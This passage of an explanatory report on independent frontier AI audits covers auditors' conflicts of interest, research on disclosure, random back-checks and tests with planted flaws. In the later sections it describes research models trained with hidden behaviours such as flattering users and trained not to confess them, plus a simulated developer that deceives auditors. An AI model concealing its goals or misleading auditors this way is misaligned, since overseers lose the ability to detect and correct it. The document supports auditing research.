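The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September with more than 100 signatories, is stricter about commercial ties than AEF-1. It calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no "other significant commercial business" with such companies, and that accept no payment or reward contingent on their findings. A consultancy with a large sales contract from a developer might satisfy clause 2.2 of AEF-1, because a customer doesn't necessarily control its supplier, but it would not meet the letter's conditions.

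Brundage and colleagues go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposing a ban on lead auditors holding equity, public registers, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. To enforce standards, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US audit regulator, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

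The main difference is that AEF-1 relies mostly on disclosure, while Brundage and colleagues would prohibit some conflicts outright. This matters for a pending job offer, which AEF-1's employment question doesn't cover. A cooling-off period would make the offer nearly worthless, and California's AB 1405 would forbid job negotiations during a covered audit.

Prohibitions would keep useful expertise out of an already small field. Former employees of developers know which logs exist and which questions their old colleagues would rather avoid. If every auditor had to wait two years after leaving a developer, some of that knowledge would be out of date when they started. A narrower rule could let former employees advise the audit team immediately but not lead the audit or decide the verdict. Similarly, Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let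 a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

### Limits on revenue from one client

One way to limit an auditor's dependence on a developer is to cap the share of its revenue that any single client may provide, typically at 10% to 15%. Financial auditing already has such limits. In the UK, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fee income, and the limit for unlisted companies is 15%.

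Frontier AI has too few developers for auditors to easily meet these limits on revenue from a single client. An auditor with six clients that pay equal fees and no other income gets 16.7% of its revenue from each, which exceeds even the looser limit of 15%. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and ten to reach 10%.

If all six signatories of the White House Accord hired the same auditor and paid equal fees, the auditor could comply with a 15% limit on income from any one client only if at least 10% of its income came from elsewhere. A 10% limit would require at least 40% from elsewhere. Unequal fees make compliance harder because the largest client then pays more than the average. A new auditor with a single client would exceed either limit, because all its income comes from that client.

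A strict cap would therefore shut out most specialist auditors while hardly affecting large firms. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so one client would have to pay it roughly $7 billion a year to reach 10%. But a client can create a conflict of interest even if it provides a small share of a firm's revenue. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the office and partners that handled the account. An investigator should therefore also calculate how much of the audit team's revenue comes from the client, and ask whether the lead auditor's bonus depends on keeping the account.

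The cap is still useful for deciding when to question an auditor. An auditor above 15% could explain how it would survive losing its largest client, and a regulator could give new firms a few years to diversify. A more radical remedy is to separate who pays from who evaluates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers this in part of its chapter on financial independence.

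### METR's donors and social ties

METR would fall under any cap on client revenue because it takes no fees from developers, not even for its review of the Hugging Face incident. It reportedly has about $71 million in funding commitments, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive.

METR says it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

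METR's free access to the companies' models is valuable beyond any one audit, because METR relies on it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The investigator should ask what this access would have cost at the normal price and which projects would stop without it.

Comparing METR's donor list with funding announcements reveals ties that its donation rule doesn't cover. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. METR's rule excludes money from a developer's employees, but neither man is an Anthropic employee.

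METR disclosed both sources of support, so the investigator should mark the donations "disclosed" and the donors' investments "not asked". The 2021 announcement doesn't show what either man owns today, or that either has tried to influence METR. The investigator should next ask METR what share of its income comes from people with stakes in developers. If one such donor provides 2%, METR could manage without the money, but a donor who provides 40% would matter more to METR than most clients do to a commercial auditor.

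Donations create a different kind of dependence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and insufficient. METR seems better protected than most, but the investigator should check when its donors' commitments end and whether the donors can withdraw them.

Personal ties are harder to measure. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. This disclosure is general and gives no names, so an investigator would want to know whether anyone on a particular assessment is close to the people whose work they are judging and, if so, whether METR took them off the relevant part.

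### Accenture and the US government's testing centre

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already had a joint business group to sell Anthropic's technology to large companies. They announced the group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. An adverse finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic never complained.

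Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership the same day the Forum published its open letter. On a plain reading, the letter's ban on other significant commercial business excludes Accenture. Accenture could still meet Anthropic's own requirement, which excludes evaluators that hold equity in the company, because a sales partnership isn't equity.

The letter isn't binding, and many of its signatories have an interest in the matter. They include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all assess frontier developers, though the staff signed in a personal capacity. A rule against other commercial business would exclude many of the large consultancies that might compete with those organisations. The rule may still be right, but a regulator shouldn't adopt it merely because evaluators recommend it.

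To check the separation within Accenture, the investigator should find out who in the firm can change a finding, whether Faculty, its specialist AI business, reports to anyone with sales targets for Claude, and whether evaluators' bonuses depend on Accenture's wider relationship with Anthropic. Without answers, a reader should treat a favourable verdict from Accenture with more caution than an adverse one, because only the favourable verdict is in Accenture's commercial interest.

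The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, has a potential political conflict of interest that checks on fees, shares and sales partnerships would normally miss. Its staff reportedly answer to the White House, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A damaging test result could embarrass the administration because its policy relies on voluntary measures. Officials could also press for a harsh finding against a company they disliked.

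Tax returns and investor lists are little help here. The investigator should instead ask who can dismiss the centre's director, who approves publication, and whether anyone outside the centre saw or changed the results before publication. The centre's testing has produced unwelcome results, including two new vulnerabilities it found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but this is weak evidence of whether it could publish a serious finding over the White House's objection.

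### The critics' case against evaluators

Bak-Coleman's critique in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) starts with donors and careers. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has heavily funded AI safety. He asks how readers would react if oil investors funded the organisations that checked on oil companies.

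His claim about donors holds for METR, as the links through Schmidt and Tallinn show. His claim about careers also holds, at least for the people he names. Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's donors. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. The Forum's letter lists him as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a further interest in the market for AI assurance.

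Bak-Coleman also published a diagram of these connections. He says he used AI extensively to make it and asks readers to report errors. The diagram links to primary sources, which an investigator should check before relying on any connection it shows.

After the first part appeared, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he devoted the second part to gaps in AEF-1. The table shows how the three codes apply to his main examples.

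| Tie | Where it appears | Covered by AEF-1's specific questions? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there | METR's process disclosures | No, because job talks aren't simultaneous employment | Disclosed |
| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | His website and METR's staff page | No, because the job had ended | Not asked |
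| Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o | His website and the GPT-4o system card | No, because the consulting had ended | Not asked |
| Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI | Goodfire's April 2025 funding announcement | Yes, if Anthropic still holds the stake | Unchecked |

The examples support his objection to the employment question. He points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, a simple rule that AEF-1 could copy. The Forum's letter cites METR's Frontier Risk Report and Transluce's mental health evaluation as early uses of AEF-1, so two of the gaps appeared in the Forum's own examples of the standard in use.

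METR didn't hide the job talks. The checklist answer of "No" was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is a link to METR's own disclosures. But disclosure doesn't settle whether that evaluator should have worked on the assessment, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to go public.

The Goodfire case is weaker. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor may have no say in its work. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, because Anthropic would gain from a competitor's bad result. But OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so Goodfire may have incentives both to favour OpenAI and to be harsh on it.

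Bak-Coleman goes too far when he describes the evaluations as clearly captured. He documents relationships that could bias an evaluator's findings, but he doesn't show that they did. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. That doesn't rule out bias elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with a general charge of capture.

METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is less useful as evidence of independence, because investors may welcome news that a company is speeding up shortly before its shares go on sale. The finding did worry people concerned about safety, and Mowshowitz called the situation "rather grim" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, which was more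 clearly unwelcome.

Bak-Coleman's stronger argument is about public trust. METR's conflict policy tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether an outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many outsiders would. By that test, even if METR can show that its staff are honest, it needs to publish enough about each tie, and about who did which work, for outsiders to decide whether to trust the assessment.

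The writer SE Gyges makes a broader case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

Gyges argues from METR's statement about social ties that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for accountants applied. The US rules list spouses, equivalent partners, parents, children and siblings, and add a general test of how a reasonable investor would see the relationship. A friendship or a former romance would fall only under the general test. METR doesn't say who has which tie, so its statement supports Gyges's suspicion but can't establish that the whole organisation would be disqualified.

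The staffing objection is reasonable. METR lists about 25 people as technical staff, six of its researchers work inside Anthropic, and it has also taken on assessments at OpenAI. That may be enough people to answer a narrow question about one training run, but not to supervise two of the largest AI companies.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. METR works inside Anthropic with permission that Anthropic can withdraw, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's only real power is to publish, and even that was subject to Anthropic's veto in October and its redactions in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

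METR once described its role more modestly than Amodei has. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its access has since grown a great deal without any increase in its legal powers. Gyges's objection therefore applies more to the comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's own claims.

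### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure helps an investigator find conflicts, but it doesn't necessarily make advice better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to the estimators.

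The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimators were accurate and others when the estimators guessed high. In one version, the estimators knew that their adviser would profit from a high guess. The averages, rounded to the nearest dollar, were:

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
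| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, so their guesses went up rather than down. The researchers suggest that the advisers exaggerated more because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned, and because they wanted to offset the discount they expected.

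*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found another problem with disclosure. People who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. A board member questioning an auditor face to face might feel similar pressure, but a journalist reading the report at home probably wouldn't.

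Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing to disclose, and they gave less biased advice.

These experiments had small stakes, and professional auditors have reputations to protect and colleagues who review their work, so we can't use the size of the effects in the coin experiment to estimate how much an AI auditor would shade a finding. The results are still a good reason not to treat disclosure as a cure. If Accenture discloses its business with Anthropic, readers know to be careful, but the commercial pressure on Accenture remains. An auditor can avoid some ties, for example by reassigning an evaluator who is discussing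 a job with the developer. If it could have avoided a tie and didn't, the investigator should ask why.

### Hope of future access

An auditor may soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back. Most conflict-of-interest forms miss this motive, which has no amount, date or document to declare, because they cover existing interests such as payments, shareholdings and jobs.

Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems that AEF-1 can't address, and a better question would only partly help. If evaluators were asked on a form whether they hope to work with the developer again, almost all would truthfully answer yes, including those that refuse fees.

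The hope of repeat business can corrupt a whole market, as it did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In the opinion article *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl recalls that banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty was years away, while a strict agency lost business immediately.

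A bank could choose among credit rating agencies whose ratings investors treated as much the same, but a frontier AI developer that dropped METR would attract attention and have few qualified replacements. A well-known auditor is therefore safer from retaliation than an obscure one. The pressure may be greatest on smaller evaluators, whose removal fewer people would notice.

METR's October review shows that the motive can be present without any sign that it affected the result. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote it under METR's older access terms but expected different ones for future engagements. They say that during Anthropic's review they changed wording, clarifications and some methodological details, but none of their conclusions. An outsider could check this by comparing the first draft with the published version, but could not check whether the prospect of better access influenced that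 draft.

The investigator can still record the conditions that make the motive stronger or weaker:

- when the current access ends, and who decides on renewal;
- whether the developer can end it early without giving a reason;
- whether the auditor keeps its funding if the developer excludes it;
- whether the developer has ever reduced an auditor's access after an adverse finding.

Written terms can reduce the pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that access agreements last several years and that their duration and renewal terms be written down and shared with the participants. It applies this test to Kenya's part in a joint international exercise on AI agents and finds that the public record gave neither the duration nor the renewal terms. An auditor with three years of guaranteed access can publish an adverse finding in the first year at much less risk than one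 whose access comes up for renewal next month. The pressure returns as the term nears its end, so ideally someone other than the team under audit, such as the developer's independent board committee, should decide on renewal.

Rotating evaluators is another option, and according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), it can reduce familiarity and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. An auditor that knows it must leave after three years, whatever it finds, has less to gain from pleasing the developer in its final year. But few organisations are qualified, so an auditor that leaves OpenAI will probably go to Anthropic or Google next, and may want a reputation for being easy to work with. Rotating individual evaluators within an organisation is easier and breaks up friendships with the developer's staff, but the organisation still has a reason to please the developer because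 it hopes for future access.

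## Testing whether an auditor really checks

A conflict of interest gives an auditor a reason to go easy on a developer, and copied text suggests that the auditor did little work. To find out whether the auditor really checked, an investigator has to compare its report with facts they can establish independently. They can do this in four main ways: repeat part of the audit (a back-check), have another firm audit the same claims, inspect the working papers (the notes, logs and calculations behind the report), or plant a flaw and see whether the auditor reports it.

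The best evidence on back-checks comes from pollution audits in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, despite apparently strict rules: an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would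 have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of these to new rules for 2009 and 2010:

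1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

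The remaining plants, the control group, continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. The researchers could then compare the auditor's reading of a pollutant with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same plant, in both groups.

In the control group, auditors' reports differed greatly from the back-checks. For airborne particles, auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants, but the back-checks found readings in that range at only 19%. Auditors reported 7% of plants as above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings met the limit, and the share auditors reported as compliant was 29 percentage points higher.

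The back-checks did not show the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have shown it if factories were cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or if the regulator had chosen a limit that most of them could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to measure and document a very low one, so the false readings hid some clean plants as well as many dirty ones.

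The comparison's weakness is that factories knew the date of the audit but not of the back-check, so some may have switched on their filters just for the auditor. This could account for part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why so many readings were just below the limit. It also doesn't explain why the gap shrank under the new rules, since those factories knew their audit dates too.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors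 joining the scheme. The same firm could be fairly accurate for one client and unreliable for another, depending on the terms of the work, so sorting auditors into honest and dishonest ones could mislead an investigator.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the control group. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty control plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution was more than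 ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomise its introduction. They argue that back-checks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate if clients could still pick the most lenient firm.

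In the control group, back-checks exposed the false readings without any change in who hired or paid the auditors. The experiment is therefore evidence that back-checks can detect false reports, but it doesn't prove that they would make AI auditors honest.

### Back-checking an AI audit

Before anyone can back-check an auditor's tests of an AI model, the developer has to preserve the exact version, settings and safeguards that the auditor tested. Once the auditor has submitted its results, someone independent of both parties picks some of the tests at random. If they picked earlier, the auditor might find out and do only those tests properly. A second team then reruns the chosen tests and compares its results with the auditor's.

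A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two honest teams will rarely get identical results. If the auditor reports 10 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts and the back-check finds 14, the difference could easily be chance. If the back-check finds 40, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The investigator should then check whether both teams used the same prompts, settings and definition of "harmful" before accusing anyone.

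Random back-checks catch habitual offenders more easily than occasional ones. If the investigator back-checks 20% of engagements, an auditor that invents results in ten engagements has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of those ten checked, while an auditor that invents results once has a 20% chance of having that engagement checked.

Back-checks reveal less if most models are safe, because even an approval given without testing will usually be right. In Gujarat, over 40% of control readings actually exceeded the limit, so back-checks soon exposed false claims of compliance. For AI, the back-checker should compare detailed results as well as verdicts, since invented figures are unlikely to match even when the verdict is right. Some audits, like METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, consist mainly of judging a written argument. For these, a back-checker could reread a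 random sample of the underlying documents and see whether they support what the auditor wrote.

The back-checker also needs the same access as the auditor. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed outside AI gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, such as a right to enter a site and inspect its records. AI auditors often depend on the developer's permission instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A back-checker under those terms could repeat some of the log analysis but could not test the model directly.

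### Inspecting working papers

An inspector should use the working papers to trace conclusions in the report back to the tests, calculations and interviews that support them, which exposes unsupported claims. They should then trace a random selection of raw results forward to the report, to see whether it omits any failures.

In a real investigation, test scripts crash, promising leads come to nothing, and auditors ask the developer's staff questions based on misunderstandings. An audit file that shows none of this deserves a closer look, because someone may have written it after the auditor had reached a conclusion.

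The auditor produces its own working papers, so the inspector should compare them with records the auditor doesn't control. For example, the developer's servers can log each query to the model. If an auditor claims 5,000 test runs and the server log contains 300, the auditor should have to explain the difference. However, the developer could alter the log, and might do so to protect an auditor it likes.

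Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading evidence by who could have tampered with it. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade. The provider's ordinary logs rank higher because the agent can't rewrite them, although the provider can. Signed records whose fingerprints are held by an outside party rank higher still, because later changes can be detected. Records from protected hardware get the top grade because the hardware also makes entries hard to fabricate.

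A genuine record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool stopped at exactly its size limit. An auditor's software could similarly read only the first part of a long log and miss an incident near the end, and the working papers would still be authentic. The inspector should therefore ask whether each reading finished, which records it was supposed to cover and what the auditor left out.

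According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest accounting firms and found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality. An AI auditor that relies on automated tools should be able to show how often those tools miss problems and raise false alarms.

### Models with planted behaviours

Planted flaws avoid the main weakness of back-checks, because the investigator knows there is something to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. Nobody knows how often frontier models have serious hidden flaws, so planting some may be the only way to guarantee a reasonable number of test cases.

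AI researchers already plant flaws to compare auditing methods. In the 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, teams tried to identify a model's hidden goal. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with access to the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) found the goal, but the team that could only send the model queries did not. Differences in skill may have contributed, but the result is a good reason not to blame an auditor for missing a flaw that was very hard to find with the access it had.

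*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger set of test cases. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained each model on either sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, and then trained it not to confess.

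The auditor in these tests was itself an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions were to identify the planted behaviour. It questioned the model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. They repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools. Some of the results were:

| Tools available to the AI auditor | Runs that found the behaviour |
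|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the auditor perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it underused some tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from a useful clue. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only the model's outputs. This is consistent with the 2025 study, because the successful team in that study also had the training data, which none of the tools in *AuditBench* provided.

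Some behaviours were also much harder to identify than others. With ordinary chat, the AI auditor identified a model's special concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

### Measuring effort as well as skill

Both of these studies measure skill rather than effort, because the auditor knows it is being tested, and even one that rubber-stamps its real work has reason to try hard on a test. To measure effort, the investigator has to hide the flaw in what looks like an ordinary engagement. An auditor that expects such a test but can't tell when it will come has to treat every engagement as a possible test.

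The list of possible flaws must be secret too. Sheshadri and colleagues published their 14 behaviours and allowed ten guesses per run. A human auditor who had read the paper could guess any ten of the 14 and include the right one 71% of the time without examining the model, which is better than the best result in the table.

The investigator also needs cases without planted flaws. An auditor can find every flaw by declaring every system faulty, and this wouldn't show up on *AuditBench* because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their rate of false alarms alongside their detection rate. In one test they describe, a verification tool wrongly flagged none of the 60 clean cases. A "clean" frontier model may have real flaws that nobody has noticed, so the investigator should examine an unexpected finding before calling it a false alarm.

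Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks dangerous biology questions in all its products. An investigator could test the auditor of this claim in several ways:

- In the documents. The investigator deletes 50 bad results from a file, so that its total no longer matches the log of test runs. An auditor who recomputes the total will notice.
- In the safeguard. On a copy of the system that no customer uses, the investigator turns off the filter for one product. An auditor who tests each product will get through.
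- In the model. The developer trains a copy to reveal a harmless code word in response to certain biology questions. The code word stands in for dangerous information.

The document test takes the fewest resources to run. It also comes closest to measuring effort alone, because recomputing a total takes almost no skill. The model test is a better measure of skill.

The planted flaw has to be detectable with the access the auditor has. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive for spotting the switch, though the experiment used small classifiers rather than frontier models. This kind of deception would therefore be an unfair test for an auditor who can see only the model's answers.

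If an auditor who checks has a 70% chance of finding each flaw, and the flaws are independent, it misses three of them with probability 0.3^3, or 2.7%. An auditor who never checks misses all three. The conclusion depends heavily on how hard the flaws are:

| Chance that an auditor who checks finds each flaw | Misses one out of one | Misses three out of three | Misses five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
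| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% | less than 0.0001% |

Easy flaws are therefore better for detecting rubber stamps. At the detection rates in *AuditBench*, an auditor as good as its AI agent would miss a single flaw like the animal welfare one about 6% of the time, but would miss all three of a set like the deference to users about 40% of the time. Before using a flaw, the investigator should try it on several competent teams that know they are taking part in a trial. Those teams will probably try harder than usual, so their success rate is likely to be somewhat higher than in routine audits.

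The three flaws must also be different enough that an auditor can't miss them all for the same reason. If finding each one takes the same unusual trick, an auditor who doesn't think of it will miss all three, and the probability of missing all three is closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

If the final report omits the flaw, the auditor may also have found it and kept quiet. Ghanem and Al-Bander model these steps separately, with one probability that the auditor catches a fault and another that it reports the fault. The working papers can help show whether the auditor missed the flaw or withheld it. If the flaw appears in the working papers but not in the report, the auditor did the work, and the investigator should find out who removed the finding. If the working papers contain no relevant test, the auditor probably didn't check.

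### Why a second auditor may add little

Suppose that two auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But they may tend to miss the same faults. If p_A and p_B are their individual miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If two auditors each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 100 faults, the first auditor misses 20. The second finds eight of those 20, compared with 16 if their misses were independent.

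Misses can be correlated for many reasons. Both auditors may rely on the same documents from the developer, use the same public tests or have learned the trade from the same people. Some faults are also hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

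Hiring more auditors doesn't solve this. A group of n auditors with correlation ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, four auditors are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the total stays below two however many are added. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

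The problem may be worst when an AI auditor uses the same model as the system it checks, because an input that fools one copy will tend to fool the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it ran on the same model as the system it audits.

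In an illustrative example, one AI agent checks a company's purchases and a second agent audits the first. Each misses 10% of faults. If 90% of the second agent's misses come from components the two share, it catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. That figure rises to 50.9% with a different vendor's model and tools, and to 85.9% with models from several vendors plus a fixed program that checks the rules without using AI.

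These percentages come from assumptions rather than measurements, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting them as detection rates for real systems. In their model, adding more agents from the same family cannot reduce the share of missed faults below 9%. But they accept a critic's point that 9% is an upper bound on this floor, and that data on pairs of auditors can't show whether a floor exists. Finding out would require testing three or more auditors on the same known faults. Whether or not there is a floor, agreement between two copies of a model is weak confirmation.

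Shared blind spots are also a concern when human auditors use AI. METR's investigators delegated much of their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in to AI agents. If those agents ran on a model similar to the ones they were investigating, they may have shared some blind spots. Auditors should therefore disclose which models they used for which tasks. Ghanem and Al-Bander would cap the grade at 1 when auditors don't disclose this, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

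Correlated misses make a second audit less useful for catching faults that the first missed, but more useful for testing the first auditor. If misses are independent, the first auditor had a 20% chance of missing a fault that the second auditor found. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance is only 10%, because the second auditor's success suggests that the fault was one of the easier ones. If the faults are unrelated to one another, the chance that the first auditor would miss three of them in a row is 0.8% with independent misses and 0.1% with correlated ones. The investigator should still check that the second auditor didn't have better access.

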